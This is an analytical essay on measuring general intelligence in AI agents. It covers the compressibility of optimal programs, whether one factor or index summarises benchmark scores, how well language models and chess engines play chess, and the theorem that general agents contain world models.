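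On the strict reading, Wyeth's claim is false whenever the shortest description of the machine and the tasks is much shorter than the program. In that case, the program can at most look random to an observer with limited computing power.

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates the difference. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple, and that AlphaZero used no human data, yet the resulting networks are large. If the random numbers used in training came from a short seed, the finished network also has a short description. But finding that network took an enormous amount of computation, so calling it simple would miss most of what it had learned.

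The inequality also shows how the strict claim could be true. The quiz answers came from coin tosses, so describing the quiz takes about 1,000 bits, and a 500-bit store of answers can be incompressible. A test that depends on millions of facts about geography, faces and vocabulary may likewise contain more information than the machine can hold. In *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, Wyeth offers his claim as the reason deep learning algorithms are simple while trained models are extremely complex. A language model's training text explains this more directly, because even if the algorithm is short, the model also depends on a huge collection of facts and phrases that have no short description.

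### Why a universal prior is different

This objection works only if a computer can calculate the scores, so it fails if E contains all computable environments weighted by a universal prior. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter defines the prior probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine, fed with coin tosses, prints something that begins with that string. We can get better lower bounds on this probability by running more programs for longer, but some programs will still be running, and in general we can't tell which of them will eventually print the string. The search for l* may therefore never determine which of two programs has the higher score.

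"The best program of length n for M and E" is still a short phrase, but it no longer corresponds to a short program that prints l*. Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs, so the inequality doesn't apply.

Under a universal prior, a program can also use any number of spare bits. A comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* suggests storing binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually halts. With the first k digits in memory, a machine can run more and more programs until those that have halted account for at least the probability given by the digits. Any program of up to k bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would raise the total above Chaitin's constant.

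The time this takes gives a limit N, and every program of up to k bits that ever halts does so within N steps. A predictor can then run each candidate program for N steps and ignore any that haven't finished. According to the comment, each further digit halves, on average, the total weight of the programs on which the predictor does badly. The digits are also incompressible up to a constant, so a program full of them would look like noise even on the strict reading.

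However, N grows faster than any computable function of k. The method suits a machine with limited memory and unlimited time, but a real machine with more than a few digits would never finish the count. The short search therefore doesn't show that the best program for a real machine is compressible under a universal prior, but we can't conclude that it is incompressible either.

The objection applies again to computable versions of the measure. Legg and Veness's test limits each program's running time, so a computer can calculate scores to any accuracy. A short search could then find a program whose score is within a billionth of the best.

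### Keeping the goal in a separate module

If E contains only one goal, an agent with Wyeth's separate goal module can at best tie l*, because L(M) includes every program with such a module. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem and note that an agent doesn't need to represent it.

In the Two Coins Game, for example, a program built for one goal can guess 1 every time. A program with a goal module would store three payoffs, multiply each by the probability of winning it and choose the largest product. This takes more memory and time, but changing the goal means changing only three numbers. If a correct guess of 2 paid $1 and any other correct guess paid 10 cents, the same program would switch to guessing 2.

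Russell and Subramanian write kM for a version of machine M with k times the speed or memory. We can define the module's overhead exactly as the smallest k for which the best program with a module, running on kM, scores at least as well as l* does on M. Wyeth's "somewhat larger computer" means that k is not much above 1.

They prove a result of this kind for agents that face different deadlines. In the example with three rules, their universal program runs the best choice for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. It therefore runs nothing, then the quick rule twice, then the slow rule. On a machine four times as fast, the slow rule finishes after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the universal program on the faster machine has a result at least as good as any program could have on the original machine. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time up to 10 seconds, it earns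 0.5525, slightly less than the 0.5775 that a program designed for that case could earn on the same fast machine.

But these tasks differ only in how much delay matters, and the same actions are better in all of them. With other goals, the loss can be enormous. Suppose the goal is to open a particular lock with a 60-bit code. A program built for that lock can store the code and open the lock at once. If the module specifies only which lock to open, and the rest of the agent has to work for any lock, the agent may need to try about 6 × 10¹⁷ codes on average. Storing the code in the module would avoid this search, but the module would then contain knowledge as well as a goal. Wyeth's estimate is plausible for goals that draw on the same knowledge and skills, but it can't hold in general.

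We also can't always discover an agent's goal by watching what it does. One player of the Two Coins Game might assign probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ to 0, 1 and 2 heads, and value every correct guess at $1. Another might think all three equally likely and value correct guesses at $0.75, $1.50 and $0.75. Each guess has the same expected value for both players, so both always guess 1. If l* has no separate module, there may be no single correct way to divide it into beliefs and goals.

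### The commenter's two conditions

Wyeth's commenter was right to require a computing budget that is not tiny relative to the channels. If a machine is too small to hold even a modest table of responses, its best program may be very short, and calling a 14-bit string random means little.

There should be an upper limit as well, because with enough speed a short program could contain a description of E and work out the best action each time, so storing answers would gain nothing. Russell and Subramanian draw a similar distinction when they speculate about which designs would remain good on different machines. On a very small machine, a slight change in speed or memory can change the best program completely, while a very powerful one can calculate ideal decisions directly. They expect more stable designs in between, though the details of the best ones may be "rather arcane". Wyeth's claim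 is also most plausible in this range, where a machine has room to store useful results but not enough time to recalculate them.

The other condition, that the utility function must not be trivial, is too weak. It excludes the case where every outcome has the same value, so that all programs tie and most of them are noise. But the Two Coins Game has a non-trivial goal and still leaves almost all of the memory unused. A better condition would be that using more memory keeps raising the score until the memory is full. The strict reading also requires the machine and tasks to contain about as much information as the program, unless the scores are incomputable.

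## Whether one number can summarise performance on many tasks

The choice of weights matters only if a different choice would change the ranking. If agents that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, most weightings will rank them in nearly the same order, and people who disagree about the right weights can still agree about which agent is better. This is the best reply to the demand to specify a task distribution, and a short calculation shows how much correlation it requires.

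### Why large baskets agree

Suppose a group of agents attempts 2k tasks, and every two tasks have the same correlation r, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together. We rescale the scores on each task to have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. We then split the tasks into two baskets of k and add up each agent's scores in each basket.

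The variance of a total is the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r. The covariance between the two totals is k²r, because each task in one basket forms a pair with each task in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can also work out how often the two baskets agree about which of two randomly chosen agents is better:

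| Tasks per basket | Correlation of totals, r = 0.5 | Pairs ranked alike | Correlation of totals, r = 0.1 | Pairs ranked alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.10 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 96% | 0.92 | 87% |

Total scores on different sets of tasks agree better than scores on single tasks, because the effects of what the tasks have in common add up while the effects of their peculiarities partly cancel out. If the sets are large, the totals agree closely even when scores on individual tasks are only weakly correlated.

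However, no single task can have most of the weight. If one task in each basket has 90% of the weight and the other nine share the rest, tasks correlated at 0.5 give totals that correlate at only 0.55. Tasks also have to correlate between baskets, not just within them. Suppose language tasks correlate with each other at 0.5, as do tests of manual dexterity, but language tasks correlate with dexterity tests at only 0.1. The total for ten language tasks then correlates with the total for ten dexterity tests at 0.18, and adding more tasks of each kind never raises this above 0.2.

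### One general ability or many small ones

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one underlying variable, general intelligence or g, explained the correlations. Researchers often measure this pattern using the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. He also cites evidence that g scores from separately constructed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95.

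When every pair of k tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/k of the variance. For ten tests correlated at 0.5, that is 55%. The share is 1/k even when the tests are uncorrelated, so 30% would be far above the 5% baseline for 20 tests but only slightly above the 25% baseline for four.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. If people have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them picked at random, then any two tests share about 250 abilities, half of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests accounts for about 55% of the variance, just as it would if one general ability produced all the correlations. Yet on average only one of the 1,000 abilities contributes to all ten tests. In another theory, mutualism,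 separate abilities become correlated because they help each other develop.

A common factor therefore doesn't imply a common cause. This makes no difference for ranking agents, because large baskets of tasks agree on the ranking either way, but it matters for improving an agent. Raising a single general ability would improve every score, while training one small ability in Thomson's model would improve only about half of them.

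A factor also describes a population rather than an individual. In the earlier example, the stronger generalist scores 0.1 higher than the weaker one on each of chess, translation and mazes, so a single number captures every difference between them. Adding the chess engine to the group makes the correlation between chess and translation scores −0.97, although neither generalist has changed. An ability that all the agents have to the same degree doesn't contribute to the factor, however much they rely on it.

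### What the benchmarks show

Several researchers have applied these methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", which is a sensible way to take the results. An early example is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a newer set of models, and Krakauer collected scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. All three found a dominant first factor:

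| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and the number of benchmarks differ, but all are higher than the usual figures for people. Ilić and Gignac mention that people get tired during long tests, which makes their scores less consistent, and that the benchmarks may have been unusually similar to one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also treats its result as a weakness of current evaluation, since many benchmarks apparently measure the same thing. If so, the agreement partly reflects which benchmarks people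 choose to build.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In their estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would give GPT-4 about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

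If this formula were exactly right, the more capable of two models would do at least as well as the other on every task, so the choice of weights wouldn't affect their ranking. We can therefore judge how well one number summarises performance by how closely the formula fits.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double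 its weight, much as listing several kinds of chess gave chess extra weight in the earlier example.

The published index uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

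Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Its summary gives medians of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, though the description of the analysis swaps these two figures. If the summary is right and the medians are typical, total scores on ten benchmarks from one category would correlate at about 0.84 with total scores on ten from another. Switching between two such sets would rarely change the order of two models that are far apart in overall performance.

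Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports some evidence of a second dimension. It finds a first component that explains about half of the variance and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name. But many scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps with values from similar models, which could hide some real differences.

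Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared several possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They tested how well each structure predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated factors without a general factor also scored 0.95, but fitted the correlations in the data less well. One number therefore predicted the answers fairly well, but a model's profile across the benchmarks added useful information.

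### Size, release dates and shared training

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a common factor. For example, if release date explains 60% of the variance on each of two tasks, the tasks will correlate at 0.6 even if their scores are uncorrelated among models of the same age.

Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on his five benchmarks. After he subtracted this trend, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. General improvement over time explains some, but not most, of the factor's strength.

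Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. It was 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, which were tested on a slightly different set of benchmarks. He says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier decline is suggestive, but it also rests on small samples.

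His finding that benchmarks tend to correlate negatively once the first component is removed is less informative than it looks. Seven of the ten pairs had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that progress in one ability comes at the expense of another. However, the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, even if they are entirely noise. Particular pairs could still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which remained positively correlated at 0.59.

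Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how model size affects the correlations between 19 reasoning and language tasks, using 4,395 models. He measured size by the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the performance expected from each model's size. If all the correlations were equal to the average, two baskets of ten tasks would correlate at 0.95 before this correction and 0.90 after it. On this evidence, most baskets of such tasks would still rank models of equal size in much the same order.

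Kearns nevertheless calls the general factor a proxy for size. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve and added size to the analysis, that dominant factor disappeared, and the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But transforming the scores without adding size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change seems to come mainly from the transformation. Size also explained slightly less than half of the variation in the original factor.

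Correcting for the number of parameters does not make models equal in every relevant way, since two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of data, common-sense reasoning was more closely linked to model size, and the ability to follow instructions depended only weakly on either. Larger models trained on more data would therefore tend to do better at both mathematics and common-sense reasoning, even if the two skills had nothing else in common. Many leaderboard entries are also modified versions of a few original models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so thousands of entries provide much less evidence than thousands of independent models would.

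Shared training methods are harder to rule out. Most language models use a similar design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also work on many skills at once because customers want them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

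The contingent explanation, like Thomson's, involves no general ability, but its common cause is the developer's budget. A well-funded company can afford more training in mathematics, coding and translation, so its models lead in all three. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for this view, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but notes that such training might also generalise well to other tasks.

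### The case for irreducible profiles

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a non-arbitrary single scale of intelligence. They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", meaning that the systems combine superhuman and subhuman abilities and sometimes make errors that few people would make. They contrast this with "familiar intelligence", which works and behaves like our own. They also question whether abilities such as recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping things with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles are parts of one general ability.

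One objection is that IQ tests measure certain kinds of puzzle-solving, which may correlate with wider abilities in people. A language model can do well on the same puzzles without having those abilities, because the correlation was found in people. This objection is sound, and it applies equally to correlations among language models, which tell us little about people or chess engines.

A single scale can work within each of two populations but fail when we combine them. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.8 among people and at 0.8 among AI systems, with the same spread of scores in each group. People are on average two standard deviations ahead on the first task, and AI systems are two standard deviations ahead on the second. In a combined group with equal numbers of each, the correlation between the tasks is −0.1. A set of tasks like the first would put most people above most AI systems, and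 a set like the second would do the reverse, however many tasks each contained.

The two views also differ on how to interpret surprising failures. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a very low score on an easy benchmark is strong evidence of low capability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an image classifier can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle without this showing that it lacks ability elsewhere, just as optical illusions don't show that people are unintelligent. They object equally to inferring broad ability from one excellent result.

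However, they say that a single scale loses much information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The measured correlations among language models are fairly strong, so their argument is stronger for comparing different kinds of agent than for comparing two language models on the usual benchmarks.

### What each side would have to show

Defenders of a single number need to show that the correlations between task scores persist when the agents have similar sizes, release dates and training data, and when the tasks go beyond what developers train for. They don't need to prove that intelligence has a single cause. If their claim also covers people and animals, the correlations must hold across a population that includes them.

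Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and whose questions haven't leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with general capability. This would be a good test, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also tend to attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the correlation seem more common than they are. Choosing the tasks before seeing any results would reduce that problem.

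Critics need more than uneven profiles to show that one number can't summarise performance. If tasks correlate at 0.5, two single tasks rank about a third of all pairs of agents in opposite orders, but totals over two separate sets of 100 tasks do so for only about 4%. A convincing counterexample would be two broad sets of tasks, each a reasonable test of general ability, that rank many pairs of agents in opposite orders. Chilson and Schwitzgebel assert that rival measures with very different results will always exist, but they don't construct such a pair.

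Even a strong general factor can't settle the order of models with similar scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) replaced a leaderboard's averages with factor scores, which left the top models in place but considerably reordered those in the middle. However, its statistical model fitted the leaderboard's data poorly. Ho and colleagues put their ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The order of those ten could easily depend on the choice of benchmarks, whereas hardly any reasonable choice would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5.

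## Whether chess skill and general ability come apart

One number summarises language models fairly well on the usual benchmarks, but it works badly once the group includes a chess engine. Chess programs have led people to make three separate claims:

- An agent can be excellent at chess without being general.
- An agent can be general without being good at chess.
- A general agent's skills come from something distinct from those skills, such as a common reasoning ability or a model of the world.

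One agent is enough to show that chess skill can occur without general ability, or general ability without chess skill. The claim that skills have a common source is about how agents work internally, so a single example cannot establish it.

### Chess skill without generality

Early researchers had reason to expect that a master chess program would have general ability. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". With 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for both sides means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. A computer examining a thousand positions a second would need more than eight days, so a program apparently had to select the moves worth examining, as people do.

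As late as 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second but could not do anything outside chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that playing chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search.

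It was a mistake to generalise from human chess players to machines. No person can examine 200 million positions a second, so a person who plays well has to rely on memory, planning and judgement, which are also useful elsewhere. A machine with different hardware could reach the same score without them.

Deep Blue's skill arguably came from its designers, who worked with grandmasters to tune how it evaluated positions, but the machine was still narrow. That argument no longer applies to the best engines, which learn to evaluate positions by playing against themselves.

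### What happens when the rules change

Legg and Hutter contrast Kasparov with Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue's engineers would have to modify it. They might even need new hardware, because they built the rules for moving pieces into custom chips.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, weakens this contrast because it teaches itself a game from the rules alone. Sereda notes in *LLMs and path autonomy* that after four hours of training it had a higher rating than Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess engine. The same method also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues trained it on nine variants of chess, including one without castling and one in which pawns could move sideways. They had to supply the rules of each variant,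 but AlphaZero learned the strategy by itself.

Whether AlphaZero is general depends on whether the name refers to the learning method or to a network it trains. The network trained for ordinary chess is as narrow as Deep Blue. The method can handle many board games, though not translation. Chollet's distinction between a learning system and the skill program it produces fits this case well.

AlphaZero's learning method also needs far more practice than Kasparov did. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, or about one for every 240 of AlphaZero's. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, whereas Kasparov could keep most of what he knew and adjust it.

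MuZero, a successor from 2019, matched AlphaZero without being given the rules. Sereda explains that it learns a model of the game from experience and plans with that model. It still needs to be told which moves are legal in the current position and who won each game, but its engineers don't have to describe how the pieces move. So the need for engineers no longer distinguishes machines from people well. Better tests are how much new experience an agent needs after a change and how much of its old knowledge it can reuse.

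### How well general-purpose models play

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore gives an expected score of about 91%.

Some language models have broad ability but little skill at chess. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models each play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. GPT-4o, which could translate, write programs and answer exam questions, won one game, lost two and drew 27. Models trained to reason before answering won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, did well enough to face a chess engine, and its estimated rating was 758, slightly above the average for chess.com players.

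Much of this weakness came from trouble using the interface rather than from choosing moves. Models without special reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions for submitting moves. The models had to request the board and the list of legal moves through separate commands. When Kolasani and colleagues put this information directly in the prompt, the score of o4-mini at low effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. *ChessArena* (2025) found a similar problem with o3 when it received no list of legal moves. The software couldn't read 51.1% of o3's replies, while only 1.6% contained readable but illegal moves. Maia-1100, a small network trained to imitate amateur players, ranked first on the *ChessArena* leaderboard.

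Language models have quickly improved at chess. According to the public leaderboard *LLM Chess*, most models in 2024 could barely compete with random play, while the more capable reasoning models of 2025 could follow the instructions and play competently. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed two chess leaderboards, both led by Google's Gemini models, with top ratings of 1810 and 1869. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lead the company's own chess rankings.

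*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates how models would rate against people on the website Lichess. It includes these results:

| Player | Estimated rating | Likely range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 1864 | 1661–2066 | 14 |
| Maia-1900, trained to imitate strong amateurs | 1816 | none given | 262 |

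The ranges overlap so much that the order of the three language models means little, but the estimates suggest that they play like competent amateurs. Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games with its developer's harness, yet a free chess engine on a laptop would easily beat it at chess. Its general ability has given it some chess skill, but far less than specialised training would.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a small language model from Princeton that reads the output of a specialist chess network and explains its moves in words. The network alone rates 2987 and Queen rates 2697, so Queen would score about 16% against the network. Without the network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This test puts the language model at a disadvantage, because its developers had trained it to rely on the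 network. If the 514 rating is based only on those games, it also requires an extra assumption, because losing every game is consistent with any sufficiently low rating.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A rating doesn't reveal whether a model has learned the rules of chess or a large number of familiar patterns. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 1,500 positions. A third came from well-known openings. Another third followed ten random moves by each side, and for the rest a computer placed pieces on the board at random. The rules are the same in every position, so an agent that had fully learned them should rarely make an illegal move in any of the three groups. These were the rates at the lowest reasoning settings:

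| Player | Well-known positions | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly half of the illegal moves recorded for Opus 4.6 were notation errors. Pleiss and colleagues count a reply as illegal if its notation is invalid. The model's average illegal-move rate was 30.4%, and 14.4% of its replies had invalid notation. Only 0.47% of Gemini's replies did, so format can't explain its results. The pattern also remained when Pleiss and colleagues checked the same moves in a second notation.

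The engine's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because its program generates only legal moves, whereas the models had to work out legality from a line of text. Even so, the results are good evidence that when the models did little reasoning, their grasp of the rules depended heavily on the position being familiar.

Pleiss and colleagues measured how much GPT-5's chess moves lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. When they raised its reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, the average loss fell by 77% in well-known positions and by 65% in positions with randomly placed pieces. GPT-5 also improved less per word of reasoning in the random positions. The researchers take both differences as signs that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

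In absolute terms, however, reasoning helped most where memory was least useful. The published figures imply that the loss fell from about 846 to 299 centipawns in randomly generated positions and from about 51 to 12 in well-known ones. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the groups of positions also differ in difficulty, so both comparisons are hard to interpret. Their GPT results predate the strongest models of 2026, so they don't establish a lasting limit.

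### Chess and general ability in people

Among people, chess skill and general ability are only weakly related. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016), Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four kinds of mental ability: reasoning with new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the person with the higher ability score is the better chess player in about 58% of pairs of people.

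The correlation between chess skill and reasoning about new problems was 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults. It was also higher among unranked players (0.32) than among ranked ones (0.14). This would make sense if general ability helps people learn chess at first and later matters less than practice. But strong players may differ less in general ability, because some of those who found chess difficult have given up. That would lower the correlation even if ability still mattered for each player.

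These studies mostly compare people who play chess. The relationship is even looser among people in general, since someone who has never learned the rules will lose to a keen young player regardless of general ability. Being generally able but bad at chess is therefore very common if we test what an agent can do now, but rarer if we allow time to learn. Most people could become passable players with some practice, and an agent that could never learn chess would be less general for that reason.

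If practising chess strengthened a general ability, chess lessons should also improve other skills. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that children who received chess lessons did somewhat better in mathematics and other subjects than children who didn't. But most of the studies had no comparison group that spent the same time on another new activity, so any interesting lessons might have produced the same improvement.

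Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments with such groups, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). The larger experiment had 233 children. One group learned chess for 25 hours, another learned checkers and a third had ordinary lessons. The groups didn't differ significantly in mathematics afterwards. A smaller experiment with Go instead of checkers gave the same result. Twenty-five hours is a short course, so a small or slow benefit remains possible, but there is little evidence that learning chess makes people better at unrelated tasks.

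An older experiment suggests that practice builds memory for familiar arrangements of pieces. In *Perception in chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, but most of their overall advantage depends on having seen similar arrangements. Masters and language models therefore both do better with familiar patterns, but masters, unlike the models, still know how the pieces move when the position is random.

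### Whether general agents must contain a world model

These results are consistent with a common source of general ability that practice at one game hardly affects. One candidate is a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model.

The term needs a definition, because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which specify how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. Their theorem has four conditions:

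- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- It accepts goals made of up to n steps, including choices between sequences, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer".
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

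In the proof, an experimenter extracts the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can choose either the goal of raising its left hand and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or the goal of raising its right hand and then having it open more than k times. An ideal agent raises the hand that goes with the more likely result.

The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent will raise its right hand when k is 6 and its left hand when k is 7. From this switch, the experimenter can estimate that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the agent. The switch would come at the same point if the door opened on 72% of pushes, so telling the two doors apart takes a longer goal, with perhaps 100 pushes. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have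 more accurate models.

If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07. For an event with probability 0.001, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know very little about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need a world model. Such an agent may have to know that pushing a door is more likely to open it than waiting, but it doesn't have to know whether pushing works 99% of the time or 1%.

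Requiring the agent to do reasonably well at every goal may be stricter than necessary, since the proof uses only a small set of goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the behaviour of agents that did well on average still revealed a fairly accurate model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other restrictions by allowing agents that choose at random and environments that they can only partly observe. For random agents, it requires δ to be below ½. This is because, in the example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide which hand to raise will succeed half the time whatever the door's probability is, so it can be at least half as good as the best agent without any information about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only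 two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to handle.

The theorem strongly supports the view that general agents have something in common, but it gives much weaker support to the view that their skills come from a distinct part. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the model. An enormous table of responses would meet that condition, even though no part of it looks like a model or does any planning. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown how an agent uses its model.

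A world model also doesn't make an agent general by itself. Deep Blue contained an exact model of how chess pieces move. The theorem could apply to a specialised chess program. A single game doesn't meet the conditions, because pawns can't move backwards, but an endless series of games against an opponent with fixed habits could. A program that could steer those games towards a wide range of positions on request would have to contain a model of chess and of that opponent, but it might still contain no information about mazes.

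### A common core or accumulated detail

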